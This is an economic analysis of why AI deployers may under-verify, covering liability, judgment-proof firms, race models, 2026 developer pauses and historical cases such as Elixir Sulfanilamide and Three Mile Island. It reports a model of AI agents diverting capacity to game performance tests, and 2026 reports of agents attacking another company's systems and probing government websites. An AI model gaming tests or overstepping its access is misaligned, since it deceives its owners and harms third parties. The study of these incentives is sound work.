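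A better model can leave the public no safer, because the firm may respond by checking less. Suppose the firm with a *D* of €1 million handles 500,000 applications, again with 5% of recommendations faulty and *ℓ* at €40. It has 25,000 faults a year and misses 1,250 of them. Now the provider releases a version that makes only 5,000 faults. *D* falls to €200,000, so the firm cuts its budget to about €69,000 and checks 75% instead of 95%. It still misses 1,250 faults. The two numbers match exactly because of the curve chosen for *s*. With other curves, the number of missed faults could rise or fall, but a firm following the first-order condition would still respond to the better model by spending less on verification.

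The example has no fixed costs, and adding them makes the choice more abrupt. A firm with a *D* of €200,000 gains about €81,000 by checking 75% of its work. If it first had to pay €100,000 for written procedures and a test suite, roughly half of CEPS's lowest figure for setting up a quality management system, it would do better to check nothing. The firm with a *D* of €1 million gains about €800,000 from checking, so it would still pay the €100,000. Cutting the fixed cost to €50,000 would take the firm with a *D* of €200,000 straight from checking nothing to checking 75% of its work.

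Scale matters less when people have to check each output separately. The formula for *s* assumes that the same budget covers the same share of the work at any volume, as with a test suite. But when people read applications one by one, a firm that expects to lose €2 on each unread application will not pay €3.33 to have it read, whether it handles 20,000 or two million. The model therefore predicts that larger firms will check a larger share only where the cost of checking is mostly fixed.

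### Firms with little to lose

A firm's expected loss can also be small because the firm is poor. In law, a party is "judgment-proof" when it cannot pay in full for harm it is liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. A court can take no more than the $30,000, so the person treats the accident as if it would cause only $30,000 of harm.

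The two firms in the table could therefore be selling the same product. If a tool has a 10% chance each year of a failure that does €10 million of harm, the expected harm is €1 million a year. A firm that can pay the full €10 million has a *D* of €1 million and checks 95% of the work, while a firm with assets of €400,000 has a *D* of €40,000 and checks none of it. The poorer firm would still check nothing if the possible harm grew to €100 million.

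Shavell shows that such a firm may also enter a business it should stay out of. A tool that earns €60,000 a year and is expected to do €1 million of harm is not worth selling, but a firm that expects to lose only €40,000 will profit from selling it.

The result depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Shavell finds that firms with very low assets then take no care, and that care rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if its care fell short of a legal standard. The poorest firms still ignore the standard, but others meet it even though they could not pay for the whole accident, because meeting it frees them from liability. In the example, where full care costs about €150,000, a firm would meet the standard once its assets reached about €3.7 million, well below the €10 million of harm. With the same assets under strict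 liability, it would spend only about €100,000 on care.

That ranking depends on care taking effort rather than money, as it does in Shavell's model. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability brings more care than negligence when care costs money. Verification mostly costs money, so the later result may be the better guide. A court also can't take money that a firm has already spent on checks. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, note that this can lead a firm to take too much care. But it isn't enough to make checks worthwhile for the firm with €400,000. The first euro that firm spends avoids 80 cents of expected loss, and the 10% chance that it would have lost that euro anyway is worth another 10 cents, for a total of 90 cents.

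Dari Mattiacci and de Geest also distinguish care that makes an accident less likely from care that makes it less harmful. When care only lowers the chance of harm, judgment-proof firms take too little. When it only reduces the size of the harm, they take either the right amount or none, because slightly reducing a loss that exceeds their assets doesn't reduce what they pay. The loan firm could limit its tool to small loans, at a cost of €20,000 a year in lost sales. A failure would then do €300,000 of harm instead of €10 million. With €400,000 of assets, the firm would reject the limit, because its yearly cost would rise from €40,000 to €50,000. With €600,000, it would accept, because its yearly cost would fall from €60,000 to €50,000. In both cases, adopting the limit would benefit society by about €950,000 a year.

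Large firms can be judgment-proof too. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares the harm that developers of the most capable models might cause with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman argues that no AI firm could pay for a catastrophe on that scale, so even the richest developer would pay no more than it owns. A much more ordinary failure would exceed the twelve-person firm's assets. Lawmakers could require firms to hold a minimum of assets or insurance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may shut out some firms that ought to be in business.

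### When customers cannot see the checks

Customers could make up for weak liability by paying more for checked products, but only if they can tell which products have been checked. George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price that reflects the average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and don't sell, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Buyers then offer even less, and the trade in good cars may disappear.

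Sellers in Akerlof's used-car market cannot choose the quality of their cars, but a software firm chooses the quality of its product, so when the price is too low it can stop checking instead of leaving the market. Suppose lenders value a checked loan tool at €12 per application and an unchecked one at €8, and checking costs €3. If lenders can tell the two apart, a supplier that checks can charge up to €4 more, which leaves it up to €1 better off after the cost of checking. If they cannot, and half the suppliers check, lenders will pay every supplier about €10. A supplier that checks then keeps about €7, while one that doesn't keeps the full €10. As suppliers stop checking, the price falls towards €8. Lenders and suppliers would both prefer to trade a checked tool at, say, €11.50, but no supplier can prove that its tool has been checked.

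Catalini and colleagues expect the same in the market for AI agents' work, where they say cheap unaudited suppliers will "inevitably" crowd out careful ones. Their model does not support so strong a claim, because they assert the crowding out without deriving it. Akerlof himself discussed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences.

### Reputation, contracts and customers who ask for proof

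Reputation gives a firm more to lose than the money in its accounts. The firm with €400,000 might expect future profits worth €2 million, which it would lose if a failure ended the business. Its possible loss is then €2.4 million and its *D* is €240,000, so it would spend about €78,000 and check 79% of the work. This is a serious objection to the judgment-proof argument, which counts only the assets that a court can seize. The objection applies least to a start-up that is running out of money, which has little future profit to protect.

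Reputation also discourages a firm from skipping checks only if customers can find out. If skipping them saves €150,000 a year, and exposure would cost the firm €1 million in future profits, it has a financial reason to run the checks only if it believes the chance of exposure is above 15% a year. The chance is well above that for a tool that crashes in front of customers, but bad lending decisions can stay hidden for years. New firms also start with no track record, which may be one reason websites kept the biggest suppliers after the GDPR.

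Contracts can shift the loss back to the supplier. A firm that has tested its tool can offer to repay a lender for bad recommendations, a promise that a careless rival would find expensive to keep. Catalini and colleagues expect AI firms to compete on such promises, selling what they call an "indemnified outcome" instead of software. In Murray's MIT Sloan article, *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini predicts that the companies able to understand and underwrite the risks will be the ones that profit. But a supplier can't repay more than it has. A lender that loses €10 million can recover at most €400,000 from the firm in the example, so contracts work worst for the firms that have the least reason to check.

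Customers can also demand evidence before they buy, much as the Federal Reserve encourages banks to validate vendors' models. This restores the missing revenue in the formula. If lenders would pay the twelve-person firm €60,000 a year more for a fully checked tool than for an unchecked one, and proportionately less for partial checks, the firm acts as if its *D* were €100,000. It spends about €35,000 and checks half its work instead of none. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect buyers to pay a premium for tamper-proof records of how an AI system produced its output, though they do not estimate its size. Such records can show which version of a model ran and who approved the result, but not whether the result was correct.

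Even well-informed customers pay only for the checks that matter to them. A lender will pay for evidence that the tool predicts default, but it has little reason to pay for evidence on whether the tool wrongly refuses applicants unless the law holds the lender responsible for those refusals.

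## Does competition make every firm verify less?

Competition does not make every firm verify less. In economic models, firms neglect safety when being first pays much more than being second and when others bear part of the danger. Under other conditions, rivals delay a release or keep to a slower pace without a formal agreement. Most of these models describe developers racing to build the most capable AI, so they apply only loosely to a twelve-person firm selling loan software.

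### A race with one winner

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave an early formal account of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). They showed how the value of being first can weaken a developer's reasons to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a similar race to build AI powerful enough to transform society.

Each of *n* firms has a capability, which is the speed it could reach without precautions and ranges from 0 to *μ*. Precautions slow a firm down. The fastest firm wins, and the more careful it has been, the smaller the risk of a disaster that leaves every firm with nothing. If a rival wins safely, the losers still get part of the benefit, and *e* measures how much worse that is for them than winning. At *e* = 0 a firm does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

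The result is easy to work out in a simple case. Let *s* be both the firm's safety effort and the chance that its AI is safe, and let its speed be its capability minus *s*. Suppose that no firm knows anyone's capability, including its own. An extra point of safety is worth only 1/*n* of a point to the firm, because it matters only if the firm wins. It also lowers the firm's chance of winning by 1/*μ* of a point, and each point of that chance is worth *e* × *s*, the difference between winning and watching an equally careful rival win. The two effects balance when

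*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

or at *s* = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two firms choose a safety of 50% and five firms choose 20%. If *e* is only 0.5, the five firms choose 40%.

If all *n* firms choose the same level of safety, each has a one in *n* chance of winning the race, whatever that level is, so they would all do better at 100%. But a firm that moved to 100% alone would almost certainly lose.

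Knowing more about rivals can make the race worse. If two firms know that they are equally capable, either can guarantee a win by being slightly less careful than the other, so safety falls to zero whenever *e* is above zero. A firm that knows it is ahead can be more careful. If it leads by 0.3 and *e* is 1, it can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still keep level with a rival that takes no precautions. The firm behind can win only by being less careful than the leader.

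All of this depends on there being a single winner. The loan market doesn't have one, because a lender that bought the large rival's tool this year can switch to the small firm's tool next year. One supplier's failure also doesn't destroy the others.

### The number of rivals and their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms with limited resources to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety slows it down but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm.

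When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of the total on speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that "the more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes".

Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to lose from AGI. Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that winning safely is worth €10 billion, that a catastrophe costs every firm €10 billion whoever causes it, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30%. With two equal firms, each expects 0.7 × €5 billion minus €3 billion, a gain of €0.5 billion. With five, each expects 0.7 × €2 billion minus €3 billion, a loss of €1.6 billion. A firm that drops out still faces the €3 billion expected loss and gives up its chance of winning, so it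 stays in the race. (In the model, the chance of catastrophe would also rise with the number of firms, which makes the loss larger still.)

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but whether it makes AGI safer when it arrives depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources make AGI more dangerous when there are more firms than that, and safer when there are fewer, because the firms then have room to pursue both safety and new capability, as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris.

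A lack of resources therefore makes developers less safe in some races but not in others. Free computing power for every developer would lower the risk per system in a race between few firms and raise it in a race between many. A grant reserved for safety might not prevent that increase, since a developer could accept it and shift its own money from safety to speed. The results compare whole industries with more or fewer firms, or with more or less money per firm, so they do not settle how one poor developer behaves among rich ones. They also do not apply to the twelve-person firm, which is not in this race.

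The key assumption is that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this shared danger, the contest for the prize, and firms' impatience for profit as separate causes. Making firms pay for the danger they create would address the first cause, but they could still race for the prize.

### Releasing early or testing for longer

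*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a choice closer to everyday verification. Two identical firms each have an AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it for one period and release it in the next. A safe product always passes the test, but an unsafe one may pass too. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can then withdraw an unsafe one without doing further harm. A firm that releases an unsafe product pays a liability that may be much less than the damage to society.

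A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Choi and colleagues say this first-mover advantage arises because users' data improves the product, a developer's own AI speeds up work on the next version, and customers are reluctant to switch.

This example uses invented figures in their formulas. The whole market is worth €1 million per period to suppliers of safe products, and an unsafe product that serves all of it costs €1 million in liability. Each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe, independently of the other. The test makes no errors, and a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market. A firm that releases early on its own can expect to lose €40,000 in the first period (€480,000 in expected earnings minus €520,000 in expected liability), so two firms acting together would wait for the test. The table gives one firm's expected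 profit over both periods.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | €365,000 | €319,000 |
| **Firm releases early** | €371,000 | €345,000 |

Each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip a perfect test, and each ends up with €345,000 instead of the €365,000 it would have earned if both had tested.

If a first mover keeps only 60%, the firm does better to wait when its rival waits (€365,000 against €348,000) and to release early when its rival does (€345,000 against €342,000). Both firms could therefore settle into waiting or into releasing early. Choi and colleagues attribute the worse outcome, in which both release early, to "fear of missing out". A believable promise to wait would prevent it, because neither firm gains by releasing early if the other waits. At 70%, each firm would have a reason to break the promise.

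Correlated risk means that the two products tend to be safe or unsafe together, as they might be if both firms rented the same model. Being first is worth most when both products are safe, because the leader has a competitor to keep out only in that case. In this example, both products are safe 23% of the time if their risks are independent and 48% of the time if their risks are fully correlated. At a 60% share, full correlation raises the expected gain from going first from €23,000 to €48,000. That is more than the €40,000 loss, so both firms release early again.

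With an imperfect test, correlation can have the opposite effect, because one firm's release shows the other whether its own product is safe. Suppose the risk is fully shared, the chance of an unsafe product is 59%, the test catches 80% of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 60%. A firm that goes first alone expects €66,000, while a rival that waits expects €164,000. If both wait, each expects €99,000. Neither goes first, although the two would earn more in total if one of them did. Economists call this free-riding, because each firm leaves the other to run an experiment that would benefit both. Choi and colleagues count it as too little entry because it lowers the firms' joint profit. But they also find that society does best when neither firm releases early, if an unsafe product does great harm and both periods matter equally.

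The outcome therefore changes as the products become riskier. If liability equals profit, the two periods count equally, and a first mover keeps 60%, then a race to the bottom can occur when the chance of an unsafe product is between 50% and about 55%. Between about 55% and about 73%, the typical problem is too little entry. Above about 73%, the firms stay out of the first period whether they compete or cooperate. The outcome in the first two ranges also depends on the quality of the test and the degree of correlation, and fear of missing out can extend races into the second range.

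When liability equals profit, a firm would release early even without a rival if the chance of an unsafe product were below 50%. That may still be bad for the public, but the cause is low liability, not competition. The threshold is 1/(1 + *L*), where *L* is liability divided by profit. A firm that would have to pay nine times its profit would hold back once the chance of an unsafe product passed 10%. For a judgment-proof firm that can pay only a tenth of its profit, the threshold is 91%, so it may skip the test even without competition.

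The model assumes that it becomes clear soon after release whether a product is safe. That might be true of a chatbot that insults customers, but not of a loan tool, whose mistakes can stay hidden for years. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that firms in the model choose when to release a product but not how much to spend on making it safe.

### Rivals who can respond

Firms that choose only once cannot punish a rival for rushing or reward it for holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' full speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

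Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 5% a year when both run at full speed, and that safety knowledge advances at 40% of that speed. If both firms keep pace with safety knowledge instead, their profits grow by 2% a year and they run no risk. Running at full speed forever is worth more to them only if the yearly risk of disaster is below 3%, the difference between the two growth rates.

Firms may keep racing even when the risk is higher, because each gains by getting ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing can last when the risk is low, and only restraint when it is high. In the middle range, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research favours restraint, but racing can continue even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI.

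Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a large lead before its rival reacts. When firms can see each other's progress, each can speed up if the other does, which makes it less tempting to break away in the first place. Information has the opposite effect in the one-winner race, where two firms that know they are level undercut each other immediately.

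Restraint also requires both firms to fear the same disaster. Two suppliers of loan software seldom do, because if one causes a scandal, the other may gain its customers.

### Market prices and misbehaving AI agents

Competition can also affect how the AI itself behaves. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models many small firms that each hand their computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent uses some of it for the firm's work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on that task. The firms compete by hiring from the same pool of workers at a wage none of them can set, rather than by racing to be first.

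The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would gain it as much as it would lose:

*m* × Π*ₐ* = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

The left side is Π*ₐ*, the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, multiplied by *m*, the share of profit the firm expects to keep after allowing for a "common loss", an event that destroys part of every firm's output. The right side is the extra score from diverting one more unit. Here *b* is the amount diverted, and *ψ* and *b*₀ set how much the agent values the score and how quickly that value declines.

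If *ψ* is 10, *b*₀ is 5, Π*ₐ* is 1 and there is no risk of a common loss, the agent diverts 5 units. If agents across the economy divert more, the amount of useful AI work left for people to build on falls, so firms want fewer workers and wages drop. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which raises Π*ₐ*. If Π*ₐ* rises to 1.25, the agent diverts only 3 units. Pinter calls this effect price discipline.

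Diversion also makes a common loss more likely, which works against price discipline. A 40% chance of losing half of all output lowers *m* to 0.8. With Π*ₐ* still at 1, the agent now diverts 7.5 units, because the loss would reduce profits but not its score. An economy may settle at a low or high level of diversion, depending on which effect is stronger.

In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to the agent. If all firms spend more on it and keep the same AI capacity, people are not necessarily better off. The agents do more useful work, so firms want more workers and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which partly restores the temptation to divert. But Pinter finds that if firms together move a little money from AI capacity to verification, they can reduce diversion and the risk of a common loss without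 sacrificing useful production.

The finding complicates the case for making verification cheaper. In this economy, a subsidy that increases verification without changing the amount of AI might achieve little, while using slightly less AI and checking it better could help everyone. But no single firm is large enough to affect wages or the shared risk, so no firm acting alone has a reason to consider those effects.

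Price discipline works only if the agent cares about the firm's profit. An agent that cared only about its score would ignore wages. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asked leading language models to suggest realistic values for his model. Their central answers imply little diversion, but he presents the exercise as exploratory, and it cannot replace measuring what agents do. All the firms in his basic model are identical, so it cannot show whether poor firms' agents would behave worse than those of rich firms.

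### Simulated races

Experiments can test whether people respond to a race as they do in the models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants recruited online each played a company racing another to develop a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. They could see both companies' progress, earnings, accumulated risk and previous move. The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, and measured each participant's attitude to risk before the race.

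In the study, falling behind drove participants towards unsafe development. This is consistent with the one-winner race, in which the firm behind has to give up more safety to have a chance of winning. It also offers some support for the idea that weaker firms are the first to compromise on safety.

The support is limited, because being behind is different from being unable to pay. A rich firm can fall behind, and a small firm can be profitable in a niche where nobody is racing. The risk of a setback in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test how readily people put others at risk, which is the main worry in the case of loan applicants. The participants played a game against one opponent, while a company's managers answer to investors, customers and courts.

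*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a companion experiment in which language models made the choices. Each model received the current round, its maximum private risk, the public state of the race and the previous moves. Some prompts also gave the company's executive a particular character. The researchers used the whole race as their main unit of evidence because each choice depends on earlier events in that race. The models tended towards extreme strategies, while human players varied more. Simulations that use language models in place of managers could therefore misestimate how many firms would cut safety.

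### What leading developers did in 2026

The largest developers have made safety promises while competing hard with each other. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a plan for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. Most such risk management is voluntary, so a company can usually change its promises under pressure from competitors.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is fairly direct evidence that rivalry can weaken a safety promise, because the new condition refers to competitors. It also matches the one-winner race, in which only a firm with a lead has room for safety. The change does not show that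 Anthropic tested its models any less.

According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. But a pledge that a company can rewrite on its own is unlikely to convince competitors.

Choi and colleagues also cite a resignation letter from the same month by Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". In the passage they quote, Sharma does not name competition as the cause, and the letter is one person's account.

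In the summer, however, developers stopped some of their work without waiting for rivals to do the same. After its agents attacked another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says that Anthropic had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again, after its agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

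These pauses show that competition does not always force developers to keep going. They fit better with the models in which firms hold back once the danger to themselves is high enough. OpenAI's pauses came after incidents involving its own agents, so fear of lawsuits, regulators and lost customers could explain them just as well as fear of a shared disaster could. The August pauses were also short and covered only part of the companies' work.

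Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

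Support for a common pace might be sincere, but it could also serve the companies' interests. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may favour common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Developers would make the same public statements in either case, so the statements don't reveal their motives. Better evidence would be whether developers slow down when they can check that their rivals have done so. Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Altman pledged to match it. Such evaluators could reduce the secrecy that makes restraint fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

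These developers are few, watch each other closely, and can withstand a delay of a few weeks. But if the twelve-person firm stopped selling for two weeks to retest its tool after a model update, it could struggle to pay its staff. Its rival would have no reason to stop too, and might not even notice. However, the firm also lacks the developers' strongest reason to rush, since no single prize goes to whichever firm improves its loan software first.

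Competition could lead a firm that supplies AI systems to lenders to verify either less or more. Lenders dislike changing suppliers, which rewards an early launch. If a rival rents the same model, the firm could instead wait and learn from the rival's mistakes, provided that they become public. Competition might also make the firm more careful, as in the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. To find out which effect is strongest, researchers would need records of what deployers actually check, in markets with many competitors and in markets with few. Two-player games and the public conduct of a few large developers cannot provide that evidence.

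## Do accidents at weak firms bring stricter rules on everyone?

Accidents at single firms have led to stricter rules for a whole industry several times, but most of the firms responsible could have paid for the checks they skipped. The drug maker behind a mass poisoning in the United States in 1937 had a laboratory and trained chemists. The operator of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was short of staff and expertise in 1979, so it is a better example of a weak firm. In 2026 the most serious disclosed AI incidents came from two of the best-funded developers.

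### How one firm's failure could burden the rest

The argument that verification costs lead to stricter rules for everyone assumes that neither lawmakers nor customers can tell weak firms from careful ones. If lawmakers could, they would have little reason to bind every firm after one firm's accident. The argument also includes a feedback loop, because complying with a new rule has a fixed cost. Some firms that could previously afford their checks no longer can, which makes another accident more likely.

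*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes it as widely accepted that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Its examples include the gas leak at Bhopal in India and Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a book that made it easier to pass the 1906 US food and drug law. Publicity can therefore lead to new law just as an accident can, whether or not the firm at fault is short of money.

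Whether new rules lead to new accidents depends on what firms do when they cannot afford to comply. Suppose that 200 firms cannot afford the checks a rule requires, and that a firm operating without checks has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident serious enough to change the law. If all 200 continue without checks, they cause one such accident every five years on average. If 150 of them close or switch to a simpler product, the other 50 cause one every twenty years. If the rule keeps unchecked products off the market, they cause none, and the industry becomes smaller and safer. Many app makers left the market in this way after the GDPR.

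### A reputation that firms share

The management scholars King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and any of them can damage. Barnett and King explain in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that firms share a reputation only where one firm's actions change how people judge the others. If lenders could see exactly how well each loan tool worked, a scandal at the twelve-person firm would not harm its rival.

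Officials have their own reasons to treat firms alike. One policy for an industry is easier to administer than many, and it leaves less room for corruption. Sometimes officials cannot identify the firms at fault. When the US government could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up.

*Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* proposes that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, meaning that it depends on whichever firm contributes least, as a sea wall's protection depends on its lowest stretch. Extra care at good firms then cannot make up for a bad one, so careful firms have a reason to help the worst. This version fits the weak-firm argument best, but it draws on a case study of European chlorine companies, which cannot show how many industries work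 this way.

Barnett and King used share prices to look for a shared reputation among chemical firms. They collected 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at US chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. For five days after each accident, they measured how far the shares of other firms with chemical operations differed from their expected value. The sample contained 735 firms. They left out the December 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, which killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, but used it to divide the period into before and after.

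Before Bhopal, an accident at a chemical firm lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. In the five years after Bhopal, the average drop was about 1.1%. From 1990, once the industry had a joint programme called Responsible Care, the drop was negligible. The firms that had the accidents lost about 1% on average over the whole period, so in the late 1980s a chemical firm could lose about as much from a competitor's accident as firms typically lost from their own.

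Investors may have expected new rules, but they may also have expected lost sales or more expensive insurance, and share prices don't show which of these they expected. One insurance broker complained that, after Bhopal, underwriters treated even harmless chemical operations as if they carried the same danger.

Responsible Care also shows that an industry can protect its reputation without becoming safer. Its members opened their plants to visitors and explained their risks to local officials. After the programme began, accidents at member firms hurt other firms' share prices less than before. But no outside body certified that members followed the rules, and Barnett and King cite earlier research in which members cut pollution no faster than other firms.

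The data give the weak-firm argument mixed support. Accidents at smaller firms hurt other firms more. Barnett and King estimate that the loss to others was roughly 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points greater when the firm at fault had a tenth of the assets. They suggest this is because large firms have better public relations. But small firms seem to have caused few of the accidents. Based on average log assets, the typical firm at fault had about a hundred times the assets of the typical firm in the sample. Large firms run more plants and attract more reporters, which may explain much of this difference. Union Carbide, whose accident changed how people saw the whole industry, was also a large company.

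### Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937

Sulfanilamide was an early drug against bacterial infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company reported that customers wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance in its laboratory, then sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people died in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. This account comes from *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981), a history in the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

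According to Ballentine, a few simple tests on animals or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. Massengill had the means to do both. TIME's *Medicine*, an article from late 1937, put its assets at $300,000. The local Chamber of Commerce, defending the company, counted more than 200 employees in Bristol, including six graduate chemists. Massengill also had 200 salesmen and branches in Kansas City, New York and San Francisco, so a mixture first shipped in early September could kill people across the country by October.

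The law did not require a safety test, and the company's owner insisted that nobody there could have foreseen the result. If that is true, Massengill never weighed the cost of a test against its possible losses, although the models of liability assume that firms do. By October 1938, relatives of the dead had collected more than $150,000 in damages, according to TIME's *Medicine* (1938), and the FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* records a fine of $16,800. Together, the damages and the fine came to more than half of the assets that TIME had reported for the company. The company survived, and a later S. E. Massengill Company brochure mentions almost 300 salesmen.

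Doctors could not tell that the company had not done the test. One who lost six patients wrote that the medicine had come from "a great and reputable pharmaceutical firm". This part of the argument fits the case well, since the company's reputation did not show how it had checked the new product.

According to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, a bill to replace the 1906 law had been stuck in Congress for five years. The deaths led Congress to change the bill's drug provisions and pass it. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, and from then on every manufacturer, whatever its size or record, had to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* describes how this requirement turned the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated adulterated drugs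 into one that increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones.

Earlier harm had not been enough to pass the bill. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, another recent drug, was still causing deaths and blindness, and that people had also died from cinchophen, a painkiller. The elixir did its harm faster, killing its victims within about two months, and the cause was clearer because a laboratory quickly identified the ingredient responsible.

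A similar thing happened in 1962, when Congress passed pending drug amendments after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Ballentine credits the 1938 act with sparing the United States a disaster on the German or British scale. American manufacturers came under new rules because of harm mostly in other countries.

The 1938 act also shows how a rule can stop the feedback. A manufacturer that could not afford safety tests could no longer legally sell a new drug, so it had to stick to older products, find a partner or give up. Some useful drugs may never have reached the market, but the act did not push weak firms into selling untested ones.

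### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, a fault in the water pumps at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, led one of the plant's two reactors to shut down. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. Instruments in the control room wrongly indicated that the valve had closed, so the staff cut back the emergency cooling water, and the reactor core overheated and partly melted. This account comes from the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors.

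The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, comes closest to the under-resourced firm in the argument. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the company did not have enough knowledge, expertise or personnel to run or maintain the plant adequately. It had too few inspectors to carry out its inspection plan. The training department employee who reviewed reports of trouble at other plants often got to them months late because he had other work. A sister company responsible for the plant's design admitted that it, too, lacked staff or expertise in some areas, although both companies were substantial.

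More staff at the operator might not have prevented the accident, because the reactor's supplier, B&W, had information it did not pass on. Relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with B&W reactors, and the company did not tell its customers. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior B&W engineer warned that operators needed more precise instructions. The Commission concluded that heeding this warning could have prevented the accident. A deployer depends on its model's developer in much the same way. The twelve-person firm could test its loan tool carefully and still miss a fault that the developer had already seen at other customers.

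The regulator's rules also had gaps. Metropolitan Edison's plan for quality checks met the NRC's requirements, but these covered only equipment classed as "safety-related", which did not include the relief valve. According to TIME's *Energy*, the operator's training programme also complied with NRC standards, which the Commission called "shallow". A firm with few resources is likely to do little more than the rules require, so gaps in the rules matter most at such firms.

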